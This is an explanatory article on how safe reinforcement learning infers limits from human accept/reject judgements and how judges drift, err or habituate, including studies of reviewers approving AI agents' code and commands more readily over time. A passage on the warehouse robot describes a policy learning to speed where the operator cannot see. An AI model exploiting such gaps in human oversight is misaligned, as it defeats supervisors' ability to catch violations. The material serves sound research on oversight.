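# Learning safety limits from human judgements that are inconsistent or change over time

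## How a policy learns a safety limit from accept and reject judgements

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts and receives a numerical reward, and training makes the better-rewarded actions more likely. Safe reinforcement learning adds a limit on harm or risk that the program must stay within while maximizing its reward. Engineers usually specify that limit in advance. When they cannot, people can watch what the program does and accept or reject it, and training infers the limit from their judgements. Researchers have tried this on quadcopters, simulated robots and language models.

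A judge, usually a person but sometimes another model, gives an accept/reject label to an action, an answer or a whole run. Judges contradict themselves, and their standard can become stricter or more lenient over weeks of work. How much this matters depends on how training uses the labels.

### Why people give verdicts instead of writing the limit down

A car may have to leave its lane briefly to avoid a pothole or an animal. Time spent off-lane is easy to measure, but Low, Gong and Kumar point out in *TraCeS* (2026) that no fixed number of seconds makes a good limit. A swerve that is acceptable at low speed around an obstacle is unacceptable at high speed on a clear road, or in bad weather. A person watching the drive can still judge whether it was acceptable.

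Even a good formula may require too much computation to use. Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, observe that a measure of unsafe driving has to account for every nearby vehicle and pedestrian, which makes it computationally demanding in a detailed simulator. Some limits also depend partly on personal preference. Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, give the example of a quadcopter flying near people, who differ in how fast they will let it fly.

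*Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) describes a line of research that infers constraints from demonstrations of good behaviour instead of accept and reject judgements. Judging a run is easier for people than performing it, because a demonstrator has to be able to produce the good behaviour. Chirra and colleagues remark that this is awkward when a person and a robot arm have differently shaped bodies.

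Bennett, Misra and Kallus (2022), in *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback*, hold that people find it more natural to give a yes or no than a numerical score, and Chirra and colleagues cite earlier evidence that people are less consistent when they have to supply numbers. However, binary labels carry less information. If a judge has accepted everything up to one speed and rejected everything from some higher speed, the labels leave the whole gap between the two undecided. With numerical scores, a program could fit a line to the points and estimate where acceptability ends, leaving only a narrow band near the boundary in doubt. Bennett and colleagues show this with a simple linear case, in which the numerical scores do better even though they are noisy and the binary labels are not.

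### The constrained objective

A policy is the system's rule for choosing what to do: given a state $s$ (what the sensors report, say), it selects an action $a$, possibly at random. The reward $r(s,a)$ measures progress on the task. The cost $c(s,a)$ measures how undesirable the step was, and a constraint caps the total cost. Written out, the problem is

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le b .$$

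Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over the runs it produces, $b$ is the largest average cost allowed, and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. This setting is called a constrained Markov decision process. In many simulated benchmarks the cost is 1 for a bad step and 0 otherwise, with $b = 25$, so a policy meets the limit if its runs average at most 25 bad steps.

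The constraint limits only the average cost, so a policy that incurs no cost in nine runs and a cost of 200 in the tenth has an average of 20 and satisfies the constraint.

Solvers commonly handle the limit by subtracting the cost, multiplied by an adjustable weight $\lambda$, from the reward. They raise $\lambda$ while the policy's average cost is above $b$ and let it fall when the cost drops below $b$. This works without trouble when an engineer supplies both $c$ and $b$. Chirra and colleagues assume that $b$ is known and learn $c$ from people. Low and colleagues assume that neither is known, which is usual when a system's only evidence is accept or reject judgements.

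### TraCeS, step by step

In TraCeS, the method of Low and colleagues, a judge watches a run and says whether it stayed within acceptable bounds. The method assumes that the judge has a tolerance, a level of accumulated undesirability at which they switch from accept to reject. It also assumes that later good conduct cannot undo a violation. The judge can therefore label partial runs too. If the first 20 steps are acceptable and the first 40 are not, the violation happened between steps 21 and 40. In the main experiments, the labels came every 20 steps in the longer tasks and every 5 in the shorter ones.

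A rejection does not identify the step that caused it. To spread the blame, a neural network called the violation estimator reads the run one step at a time and outputs a factor $f_t$ between 0 and 1 for each step. The product of the factors is the predicted probability that the run has not yet violated the limit:

$$\hat P(\text{not yet violated after } T \text{ steps}) = f_1 \times f_2 \times \cdots \times f_T .$$

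If a run has four steps with factors 1.0, 0.98, 0.5 and 1.0, the product is 0.49, and nearly all of the drop comes from the third step. Since no factor can exceed 1, the predicted probability can only fall or stay level from step to step, which matches the assumption that violations are irreversible. The network also keeps a summary of the run so far, so it can give the same action a different factor in a different context.

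Training compares the product with the judge's label using cross-entropy, a standard penalty for wrong probabilities. The penalty is $-\log \hat P$ for an accepted run and $-\log(1-\hat P)$ for a rejected one. For a run that the estimator gives a 95% chance of being acceptable, the penalty is about 0.05 if the judge accepts it and about 3 if the judge rejects it. With enough data and a flexible enough network, the total penalty is lowest when the estimator's probability for each kind of run equals the share of such runs that the judge accepts. Mixed verdicts on similar runs therefore move the predicted probability away from 0 and 1.

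Differences between accepted and rejected runs determine the factors. Steps that are common in accepted runs keep a factor near 1 even when they also appear in rejected runs, while steps found mostly in rejected runs get a low factor. A low factor shows only that a step is associated with rejection, and Low and colleagues call the result a surrogate for control, not a recovery of the true hidden cost.

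The policy comes next. With $c$ and $b$ both unknown, the method replaces the cap on cost with a demand on the verdicts: the expected acceptance rate must be at least $d$. Low and colleagues set $d = 0.9$, so at least 90% of runs should be acceptable. Existing solvers, however, want costs that add up over steps, and the estimator supplies factors that multiply. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. The surrogate cost of a step becomes $-\log f_t$, the threshold becomes $-\log d$, and the requirement reads

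$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t -\log f_t\Big]\le -\log d .$$

This constraint has the same form as the original, and any standard solver can handle it. For $d = 0.9$ the right-hand side is about 0.105. The sum over a run is its risk score, a learned number that measures how unacceptable the run appears. The learned limit is the boundary that training infers in this way and that the policy must then respect.

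The change of form makes the requirement stricter. By Jensen's inequality, the average of the logarithms is never larger than the logarithm of the average, so a policy that meets the new requirement also meets the old one (to the extent that the estimator's predictions are right), but a policy that meets the old one may not meet the new one. Suppose nine runs in ten have a predicted probability of 0.99 and the tenth has 0.2. The average probability is 0.911, which meets the target of 0.9, but the average surrogate cost is 0.17, well over the limit of 0.105, so the solver keeps adjusting the policy. A run's surrogate cost rises with the estimated probability that it deserves rejection, so a nominal 90% target can require a good deal more than 90%. This may partly explain why Low and colleagues saw little difference between targets of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.99 on four tasks. Costs did rise at a target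 of 0.5. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the average cost was 18.0 at $d = 0.9$ and 49.1 at $d = 0.5$.

An engineer chooses the target $d$, which sets how often the policy must produce an acceptable run. The judge's tolerance, which determines whether a given run is acceptable, is separate from $d$ and reaches the program only through the labels. If the judge becomes stricter, $d$ stays at 0.9 but fewer runs count towards it.

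This process runs in a loop. The current policy produces runs, and the program sends the judge those whose risk scores are most uncertain relative to their size. The program stores the new labels with the old ones and retrains the estimator on both. The solver then updates the policy against the revised surrogate costs. The cycle has to repeat because an improving policy reaches situations that were not in the estimator's training data. Low and colleagues keep the old labels because a network trained only on recent examples tends to become less accurate on earlier ones.

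The trained policies kept their average cost below the hidden threshold of 25 in all 12 simulated control tasks. Training used between about 2,600 and 8,800 labelled runs per task, plus an initial set to start the estimator. Policies trained with a simpler estimator, which tried to learn the cost and the threshold separately, exceeded the threshold on seven of the 12 tasks. Staying below the threshold reduced performance somewhat. On the four-legged Ant task, the reward was 2,885, compared with 3,313 for a solver that knew the true cost.

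A program produced the labels in those experiments by comparing the simulator's cost with the threshold. Low and colleagues ran only one test with a human judge, and it was small. The annotator watched a simulated two-legged runner and rejected any run in which it fell within 150 steps. After 100 labelled runs for each of three random seeds, 66.7% of the TraCeS policies' runs stayed upright, compared with 50.0% for Chirra and colleagues' method and 33.3% for the simpler estimator. Results varied enough between seeds that the ranking is tentative. Falling is also fairly easy to identify, so the test involved little of the personal tolerance that makes human verdicts necessary.

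### Other forms of judgement

The same pattern of labels, a learned cost and a constrained policy appears with judgements on other scales. Bennett and colleagues ask whether a single action is safe in a given state. Their running example is a cleaning robot that should keep away from staircases and electrical cords. The algorithm keeps every candidate safety rule that fits all the labels so far and permits only actions that all the remaining rules classify as safe. Under their assumptions, the robot never takes an unsafe action, even during training. These assumptions include that one of the candidate rules is correct and that the robot has a safe fallback, such as standing still.

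Chirra and colleagues work between the two scales by cutting a run into segments and asking the judge to reject any segment in which something unsafe occurs. Each step gets its segment's label, and the program counts a step as unsafe if it appears more often in rejected segments than in accepted ones. The program also counts harmless steps as unsafe if they tend to occur next to dangerous ones, so its errors are on the cautious side.

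A judge can also stop the machine. *Learning Constraints From Human Stop-Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (Poletti, Testolin and Tschiatschek, 2023) models a stop as more likely when the judge expects more cost to follow. Feldman and colleagues use the states in which people stopped a run to define a region that triggers a warning.

For language models, the prompt is the state and the answer is the action. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had crowdworkers mark an answer safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. The crowdworkers also ranked pairs of answers by harmfulness and, separately, by helpfulness. The safety labels and harmfulness rankings train a cost model whose output is positive for harmful answers and negative for harmless ones. The language model is then trained to maximise helpfulness subject to a cap on expected cost. Dai and colleagues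 would have preferred to constrain every answer, but found that hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they constrained the average cost instead.

That formulation is still the standard one. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) and *BSO* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) both start from it, but *BSO* drops the separate cost model and trains directly on pairs of answers with a safety label on each. When the more helpful answer is unsafe and the other is safe, the method swaps them, so that the policy learns to imitate the safe one. A single wrong label can therefore reverse a training example. When both answers are unsafe, the method discards the pair.

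Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) combine safe/unsafe labels with comparisons between runs in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*. They argue that the usual statistical model can classify runs correctly and still underestimate their average cost. One accident tends to lead to others, so a few runs are extremely costly, and a model fitted to rankings tends to miss these extremes. Because the constraint applies to the average cost, an unsafe policy may appear to satisfy it. Their method addresses this by pushing the estimated cost of rejected runs further above the boundary.

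### Four reasons why verdicts differ

Suppose a judge accepts a run in March and rejects a similar-looking one in June. The judge may have made a mistake. For example, an operator might look away at the wrong moment and accept a run they would reject on a replay. Such mistakes are called label noise. They depart from the judge's own standard at the time and follow no trend.

The two verdicts may also come from two people. Poletti and colleagues showed 100 volunteers the same videos of a simulated agent and asked whether and when they would stop it. In each video, the volunteers chose a range of stopping times. Judges can disagree like this even if each is perfectly consistent, but their disagreement looks like noise when the labels are pooled without a record of who gave each one.

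Judgements may also differ because the standard has changed. For example, a safety driver might tolerate two seconds outside the lane in the first month but reject the same two seconds in the third. Unlike noise, this drift has a direction, so collecting more labels over the same period does not average it out.

The last possibility is that the situation has changed while the judge has stayed the same. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler, 2026) gives the example of obstacles that move over time. A route that was safe last week may now pass too close to one. The policy can also change during training and produce different runs from one week to the next, so the rejection rate may rise or fall because the judge is seeing different behaviour.

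The standard methods account for the changing policy by retraining on fresh runs, but they assume that the judge follows one fixed labelling rule. Feldman and colleagues explicitly state that the set of unsafe states does not vary with time. Chirra and colleagues posit a single true cost function behind all the labels, and Poletti and colleagues describe a judge's caution with two constants. The assumption makes Bennett and colleagues' algorithm brittle, because one mistaken label removes the correct rule from the list of candidates, and two opposite labels for the same action in the same state leave no candidates.

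Low and colleagues ask only that the rule be "reasonably consistent" during training. They note that further calibration or adaptation may be needed if operators become stricter. They repeated the experiment on four tasks with the hidden threshold at 50 instead of 25, and the policies stayed under it. But the threshold was fixed within each experiment, so they did not test a rule that changes while the stored old labels are still in use.

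### A warehouse robot with a changing operator

A small invented case makes the problem easier to follow, and the later sections return to it. A robot carries goods through a warehouse where people are walking. It earns reward for deliveries. One operator watches its runs and rejects any run in which the robot passes a person faster than the operator's tolerance. At the start the tolerance is 1.0 metres per second. It then falls steadily, reaching 0.7 m/s after 1,000 judgements, so that after $n$ judgements it stands at

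$$1.0 - 0.0003\,n \ \text{ m/s}.$$

The numbers are made up for illustration. A real warehouse could set a speed limit directly instead of learning one. The example uses speed because the right verdict is known at every moment, so a learned limit can be checked against it. Speed also fits the assumption that violations are irreversible, since slowing down later does not undo a pass that was too fast.

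Passes at 0.7 m/s or slower are always acceptable, and passes faster than 1.0 m/s are always unacceptable. Between those speeds, the operator's verdict changes over time. The operator accepts a pass at 0.95 m/s for the first 166 judgements and rejects it from then on. At 0.85 m/s the change comes after judgement 500, and at 0.75 m/s after judgement 833. The robot, the floor and the operator's attention all stay the same, and nobody else gives verdicts, so every contradiction among the 1,000 labels is due to drift.

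## Why people become stricter or more lenient over time

The warehouse example does not explain why the operator's tolerance falls. Psychologists have studied such changes for decades, mostly in people who look for something rare, such as a tumour in a scan or a weapon in a suitcase. In some experiments people became stricter as the target grew rare, and in others they became more lenient. The direction appears to depend largely on whether anyone tells them if their answers are correct. People who supervise AI systems also change because they find out what they want from the system and get used to approving its work.

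### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory describes yes-or-no decisions with two quantities. Sensitivity measures how well a judge can tell unacceptable cases from acceptable ones. The criterion is the point at which the judge switches from "acceptable" to "unacceptable". Two operators may be equally good at seeing how fast a robot passes someone and still set different speed limits.

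Researchers calculate both quantities from two rates. The hit rate $H$ is the share of unacceptable runs that the judge rejects, and the false alarm rate $F$ is the share of acceptable runs that the judge rejects. Then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\big[z(H)+z(F)\big],$$

where $d'$ is the sensitivity, $c$ is the criterion, and $z$ turns a proportion into a distance from the middle of the normal curve, in standard deviations. A proportion of 50% gives 0, 84% gives about 1, and 16% gives about −1. Some invented judges show how the two quantities come apart:

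| Judge | Unacceptable runs rejected | Acceptable runs rejected | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 84% | 16% | 2 | 0 |
| Stricter | 93% | 31% | 2 | −0.5 |
| More lenient | 69% | 7% | 2 | +0.5 |
| Noisier | 69% | 31% | 1 | 0 |

A stricter judge catches more bad runs only by also rejecting more good ones. Drift in tolerance is this kind of shift in the criterion, $c$. Label noise instead lowers sensitivity, $d'$, because random slips cause both missed violations and needless rejections.

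Psychologists call a judge with a high $c$ "conservative", meaning reluctant to report a target. When the target is a safety violation, a conservative judge is therefore lenient, which is easy to get backwards when reading this literature.

The formulas also require knowing which runs really are unacceptable. When the limit is a matter of personal tolerance, there may be no correct answer. In that case, researchers can place the cases on a scale and see where the verdicts change. For the warehouse operator, the scale is speed, and the criterion is the speed at which the operator switches from accepting runs to rejecting them.

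### When violations become rare

*Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) studied how people apply a category when its members become rare. In the first experiment, 21 students looked at 1,000 dots, one at a time, and decided whether each was blue. The dots ranged from very purple to very blue, and the students received no feedback on their answers. About half of the first 200 dots came from the blue end of the range. That share then fell in steps for one group, reaching 6% from dot 351 onwards, and stayed at 50% for the other.

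By the last 200 dots, the students who now saw few blue dots were calling some dots blue that they had earlier said were not blue. The other group answered as it had at the start. Levari and colleagues call this widening of a category "prevalence-induced concept change".

The effect still appeared when the researchers warned participants that blue dots would become less common, when the share of blue dots dropped from 50% to 6% in a single step, and when the researchers asked participants to answer consistently and offered $10 to the five most consistent. The regression estimates suggest that the money reduced the effect but did not remove it, and that the request alone did not reduce it. When the researchers made blue dots more common instead, participants called fewer of the in-between dots blue.

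In the experiment closest to safety judging, 84 students acted as members of a research ethics board and approved or rejected 240 short proposals for studies on human volunteers. The researchers had used other people's ratings to sort the proposals into ethical, ambiguous and unethical. One ambiguous proposal was to give volunteers a plant as a remedy for itching, although it actually causes itching. Unethical proposals made up a third of the first 96. For one group, that share then fell to about 4% of the last 72, and those students rejected ambiguous proposals more often at the end than at the beginning. The share stayed steady for the other group, which did not reject ambiguous proposals more often over time.

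A likely explanation is that people compare each case with others they have recently seen. Once the clearly bad cases are gone, a borderline case is among the worst they see. The same could happen in the warehouse as the policy learns from rejections and produces fewer violations. When almost every pass is at 0.8 m/s or below, a pass at 0.9 m/s stands out.

It is uncertain how strong the effect would be there. Levari and colleagues tested Harvard students in single laboratory sessions. *‘Concept creep’ in perceptions of mental illness* reports the same widening when people judge which symptoms count as mental illness, but the effects were small.

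### When rare targets go unnoticed

Radiologists and airport screeners also look for rare things, and research on visual search has found the opposite tendency. As targets become rarer, people miss a larger share of them, which is called the low-prevalence effect. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which lowering the prevalence alone raised the miss rate from 10% to 30% or 40%.

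A meta-analysis combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a condition where targets were rare (1% to 30% of cases) with one where they were moderately common (40% to 60%). Sensitivity was about the same in both, but people wanted more evidence before reporting a target when targets were rare. This difference in criterion was 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect. A safety judge who changed in this way would have become more lenient.

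The true shift is probably smaller than 1.8. Small studies reported larger shifts than big ones, which tends to happen when weak results stay unpublished, and the researchers could analyse fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that qualified. The direction of the shift is more certain. Caruso and colleagues calculate that, even allowing for the variation between studies, a new experiment would very probably find a shift in the same direction.

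In search tasks, people can also miss a target because they stop looking. Caruso and colleagues describe a second threshold, separate from the criterion, that sets how long someone searches before answering no. A judge who watches a long run or reads a long program can stop paying attention halfway through and accept a violation without having become more tolerant of it.

### Feedback on correct answers

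Many of the search experiments told people after each answer whether it was right, and the dot experiments did not. *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021) tested whether this difference explains the conflicting results. Participants judged 600 dots with feedback and another 600 without. In both conditions, the share of blue dots fell from 50% to 10% after the first 200. Once blue dots were rare, the 51 people in the analysis became less willing to call a dot blue when they had feedback and more willing when they did not. Their ability to tell blue dots from the others hardly changed.

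Lyu and colleagues' explanation is that people can keep track of how often they say yes and, if someone tells them, what kind of mistakes they make. Suppose the first judge in the table above sees 100 runs, of which 50 are unacceptable. The judge rejects 50 runs, with 8 needless rejections and 8 misses. If only 10 of the 100 runs are unacceptable and the judge's criterion has not moved, the judge rejects about 23, with about 14 needless rejections and 2 misses.

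Without feedback, the judge can notice only that rejections have fallen from 50 to 23, and may suspect that they have become too lax and start rejecting more. A judge who gets feedback learns that nearly all of their mistakes are needless rejections and starts rejecting less.

The pooled search experiments support part of this account. Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every answer increased the shift towards leniency by almost one standard deviation, although the margin of error is wide. Without feedback, the shift was smaller, and in some realistic tasks it disappeared, but people did not reliably become stricter. Summaries at the end of a block of cases had no clear effect, and all the evidence on them came from one publication.

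In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025) showed photographs of white blood cells to 25 novices and 21 medical professionals, most of them laboratory technologists, and asked whether each was a blast cell, a possible sign of leukaemia. Blast cells made up half of the first 120 images and a fifth of the next 240. With feedback, both groups became less willing to report a blast cell, though the professionals' criterion moved less. Without feedback, neither group's criterion moved reliably. Among novices who started without feedback, the criterion $c$ went from 0.04 to −0.09, a shift towards strictness that could easily be chance.

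The missing reversal may be related to how clear the standard is. Whether a research proposal is ethical depends partly on who is judging, whereas a cell either is or is not a blast cell, even though experts can disagree (three specialists agreed on 547 of the 748 images). Lyu and colleagues reviewed earlier work and found that people widen a category most consistently when it has no clear reference standard, but they note that no study has systematically compared clear and unclear standards.

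Knowing the prevalence can have the same effect as feedback. Lyu and colleagues cite a study in which participants learned at the start of each block how common blast cells would be. They became more reluctant to report the cells when they were rare, even though nobody corrected their answers. But when Levari and colleagues told some participants that blue dots would become less common, those participants still widened what they counted as blue. They knew the direction of the change but not its size, which may be why the warning had so little effect.

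When feedback makes people stricter or more lenient, the change can also last after the feedback ends. Wolfe (2022), in *How one block of trials influences the next*, collected more than 300,000 decisions from 803 people who sorted pictures of skin lesions into cancers and harmless moles. The pictures came in blocks of 80. After a block with full feedback, people were less willing to report cancer in the next block if the earlier one had contained few cancers, and more willing if it had contained many. Blocks without feedback had no clear effect on the next block. The delay between blocks, which ranged from minutes to days, made no significant difference.

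A training session with an answer key may set the standard that new judges apply when they later work unsupervised. A judge who trains on a set where half the examples are bad may start out stricter than one who trains on a set where most are good.

### Criteria that change by grading

In these experiments the participants had no good reason to change their standards. Judges in real work sometimes do, because they learn something about what they are judging. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine software practitioners build automatic checks for the output of a language model that picked out named entities, such as companies, from 100 tweets. The practitioners marked outputs as good or bad, and a program searched for checks that matched their marks. The practitioners discovered the criteria they needed for grading by doing the grading,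 which Shankar and colleagues named criteria drift.

Some participants added a criterion after seeing a kind of bad output they had not thought of. Others reinterpreted a criterion they already had. Two of them first marked down any output containing an entity that was not a proper noun, but after seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns. Another, who said "I think it's hard to know until you see it," noticed that some outputs kept the hashtag in "#Nike" while others gave "Nike", and began to wonder what the rule about hashtags should be.

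Criteria drift can therefore make people stricter or more lenient. Adding a criterion makes a judge stricter, while changing "all" to "most" made these two more lenient. Unlike the shifts in the dot experiments, criteria drift may also improve the standard. If an engineer treated the first grades as correct and the later ones as errors, the system would learn the criteria of someone who had not yet seen the outputs.

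Several participants went back to change earlier grades. One instead twice marked an output as bad only to stay consistent with previous marks. Labels like these agree with each other but hide that the judge has changed their mind. The study observed only nine people for about an hour each, so it gives little idea of how often people revise their grades or whether they eventually stop.

### Reviewers who approve more over time

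*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tests whether people who review code written by AI agents, such as GitHub Copilot and Devin, become more lenient over time. An agent proposes a change to a public software project, and a reviewer approves it, requests changes or only leaves comments. The study followed 400 repeat reviewers through 11,429 reviews over seven months.

Yu and colleagues sorted the reviews into ten groups by how much reviewing the person had already done. From the first group to the last, approvals rose from 27.9% to 42.4% and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Comments on particular lines of code also fell, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

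The change within individual reviewers was smaller. When Yu and colleagues split each person's reviews into an earlier and a later half, the average approval rate rose from 30.5% to 36.6%. About half of the reviewers (52%) became more approving, 28% became less approving, and the rest did not change.

The researchers checked several other explanations. The proposed changes did not get shorter, so smaller jobs do not explain the rise in approval. In separate regressions for 343 reviewers, approval tended to rise with a reviewer's experience and hardly at all with the calendar date. Reviewers had not become more lenient in general, either. In the same projects, approval of code written by people fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June, while approval of the agents' code rose from 30.7% in January to 41.7% in July.

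Better code could also explain these changes. Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality, and the main agents were all updated during 2025. The comparison with human code doesn't rule this explanation out, because if only the agents improved, only their approval rate should rise. The researchers argue that the drop in comments points to habituation, since reviewers with good reason to trust the agents would still inspect the code as closely, but better code also gives reviewers less to comment on.

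The regressions are better evidence against this explanation, because updates to the agents should show up as an effect of the date. However, experience and date increase together for every reviewer, and half of the reviewers had 17 reviews or fewer, so their effects are hard to separate.

Habituation would differ from a change in tolerance because it would lower a reviewer's sensitivity to faults without changing their standard. A reviewer who skims may approve a fault that they would reject if they noticed it. A program given only the verdicts cannot easily distinguish habituation from drift toward leniency, because both increase the share of approvals.

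*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to use it, and in each session it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. Better work by the AI cannot explain this difference, because the command was clearly dangerous whenever it appeared.

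Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so this decline comes from comparing different people, and those who got through 50 requests may have been less careful to begin with. The testers also worked in a test environment, where they had less to lose than on their own projects. Anthropic used the figures to argue for replacing manual approval with an automatic classifier.

The same source gives some evidence that people do not become more lenient about everything. In ordinary use, they approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents. They seem to be far more selective about a whole plan than about one command among dozens.

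### Approval and interruption

Experienced users let an AI agent act without approval more often, but they also interrupt it more. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares users of Claude Code by the number of sessions they have completed. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. Experienced users interrupted the agent in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about 10 sessions, so the rise in unapproved runs alone doesn't show that people become more lenient.

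Anthropic's explanation is that people change how they supervise. New users approve each action before it happens, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

Neither figure measures tolerance directly. Claude Code asks for approval of every action by default, so part of the rise in automatic approval may come from users changing a setting they never liked. Users interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of cases), and in 17% of cases they interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. People who go on to complete 750 sessions may also have been different from other users to begin with.

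The contrast still matters for a system that learns from its users. Experienced users would appear lenient if the system learned only from permission requests, but could appear strict if it learned from interruptions, as Poletti and colleagues' method does.

### What to expect from a safety judge

Whether a judge becomes stricter or more lenient as violations grow rare also seems to depend on feedback and on how clear the standard is. An operator who never hears whether a verdict was right, and whose limit is partly a matter of taste, resembles the students on the ethics board and is likely to become stricter. If the operator gets the correct answer after every verdict, the search experiments suggest that the operator will become more lenient. If the standard is clear and there is no feedback, the blood-cell results suggest that the operator's judgements will change little.

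Most safety supervision provides only partial, one-sided feedback. If an operator accepts a fast pass and nobody is hurt, the verdict looks right, even if the pass was too fast. If the operator rejects it, nobody may find out whether it was harmless. Wolfe describes a different imbalance at airports, where screeners may learn that they were wrong to flag a bag, because someone opens it on the spot, but probably hear nothing about a weapon they missed. In both settings, the feedback gives people more reason to become more lenient than to become stricter. The strength of this effect is unclear, since most experiments gave either complete feedback or none.

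Professional experience offers limited protection against becoming more lenient when violations are rare. In *When experience does not promote expertise*, Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson (2021) asked people to compare faces with identity cards. Their first experiment included 24 professionals with at least a year of experience in checking cards. Like the other participants, the professionals accepted a larger share of the fake cards when 10% of the cards were fake than when half were.

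Time scale is a bigger obstacle to applying these findings. Most of the experiments lasted about an hour, and Wolfe's ran for six days, but a robot's operator may give verdicts for months. Most of the low-prevalence conditions pooled by Caruso and colleagues had targets in 2% to 5% of cases. Few studies went below 1%, though a well-trained robot's rate of unsafe behavior might be that low. The experimenters also set the target rate in advance, while in training the judge's verdicts affect what the policy does next.

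The dot and ethics experiments predict that the warehouse operator, who gets no feedback and watches a robot that keeps slowing down, will become less tolerant, as the example assumes. Different working conditions could reverse this change. If a manager reported every needless rejection, the operator would probably become more lenient. An operator who had to review hundreds of videos a day might also accept more runs, but mainly because they were no longer watching closely.

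## What inconsistent labels do to a learned limit, and how training can correct for them

Suppose for now that the warehouse operator's tolerance stays at 1.0 m/s and that every contradiction among the labels comes from slips of attention or judgement. These slips can make the robot too cautious or too reckless, depending on whether the operator labels safe behaviour as unsafe or unsafe behaviour as safe. Training can correct for them, but only with some knowledge of how often the operator errs.

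### How errors shift the acceptance rate

Let $p$ be the share of a policy's runs that are acceptable by the judge's own standard. The judge wrongly rejects a share $a$ of the acceptable runs and wrongly accepts a share $f$ of the unacceptable ones. The accepted runs then include $(1-a)p$ that deserved it and $f(1-p)$ that did not, so the acceptance rate in the labels is

$$q = (1-a)\,p + f\,(1-p).$$

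A method such as TraCeS requires the acceptance rate to reach a target $d$. It has only the labels to go by, so in effect the target applies to $q$ and not to $p$. Solving $q \ge d$ for $p$ gives

$$p \ge \frac{d-f}{1-a-f},$$

as long as $a+f$ is below 1. For a target of 0.9, the policy needs the following share of truly acceptable runs:

| Wrongful rejections, $a$ | Wrongful acceptances, $f$ | Share of acceptable runs needed, $p$ |
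|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.900 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.944 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 1 |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | out of reach ($q$ is at most 0.8) |
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.889 |

When a judge wrongly rejects acceptable runs, the learned policy can become too cautious. If the judge rejects one good run in ten, a policy has to be flawless to reach a 90% acceptance rate, and if the judge rejects one in five, even a flawless policy reaches only 80%. The solver then keeps raising the weight $\lambda$ on the constraint, so reward counts for less and less, and the robot may end up barely moving. This can happen even with a careful judge. The judge at the start of the signal-detection table, who rejects 84% of unacceptable runs and 16% of acceptable ones, would give no policy an acceptance rate above 84%.

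Wrongful acceptances make a policy unsafe, but they affect the overall rate less, because a policy near its target produces few unacceptable runs for the judge to miss. If $a$ is 0 and the judge misses one unacceptable run in ten, the share of unacceptable runs can rise from 10% to 11.1%. Even if the judge misses half of them, the share can rise only to 20%.

These figures assume that every unacceptable run is equally likely to be mislabelled, which can stop being true as the policy trains. Suppose the operator cannot see one aisle properly and accepts every pass there. At first, one fast pass in ten happens in that aisle, so $f$ is 0.1. Because speeding there is never penalized, a robot that earns reward for deliveries will learn to do it. If 40% of its passes are eventually fast ones in that aisle and it speeds nowhere else, then 40% of its passes are unacceptable and $f$ has risen to 1,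 even though the operator accepts every pass.

### Tests with deliberately wrong labels

Low and colleagues flipped the labels on partial runs at random, in both directions, which corresponds to equal values of $a$ and $f$. They corrupted the estimator's initial training data as well as the later labels, and allowed 1,000 labelled runs for each policy. The hidden threshold was a cost of 25. Average cost and reward over eight random seeds were as follows, with the reward in brackets:

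| Task | No flips | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 16.3 (2,522) | 15.9 (2,607) | 24.4 (2,293) | 17.2 (2,346) |
| Hopper | 18.0 (1,426) | 33.9 (1,344) | 27.3 (1,373) | 49.0 (1,310) |
| AntRun | 23.0 (494) | 21.0 (469) | 18.8 (364) | 25.8 (310) |
| CarRun | 21.4 (566) | 17.8 (544) | 11.7 (532) | 27.4 (457) |

With up to 10% noise, AntRun and CarRun show lower costs and lower rewards, as the formula predicts. Low and colleagues attribute this caution to the logarithms in their constraint. Noise makes the predicted probabilities vary more, which widens the gap between the average of the logarithms and the logarithm of the average and makes the constraint stricter.

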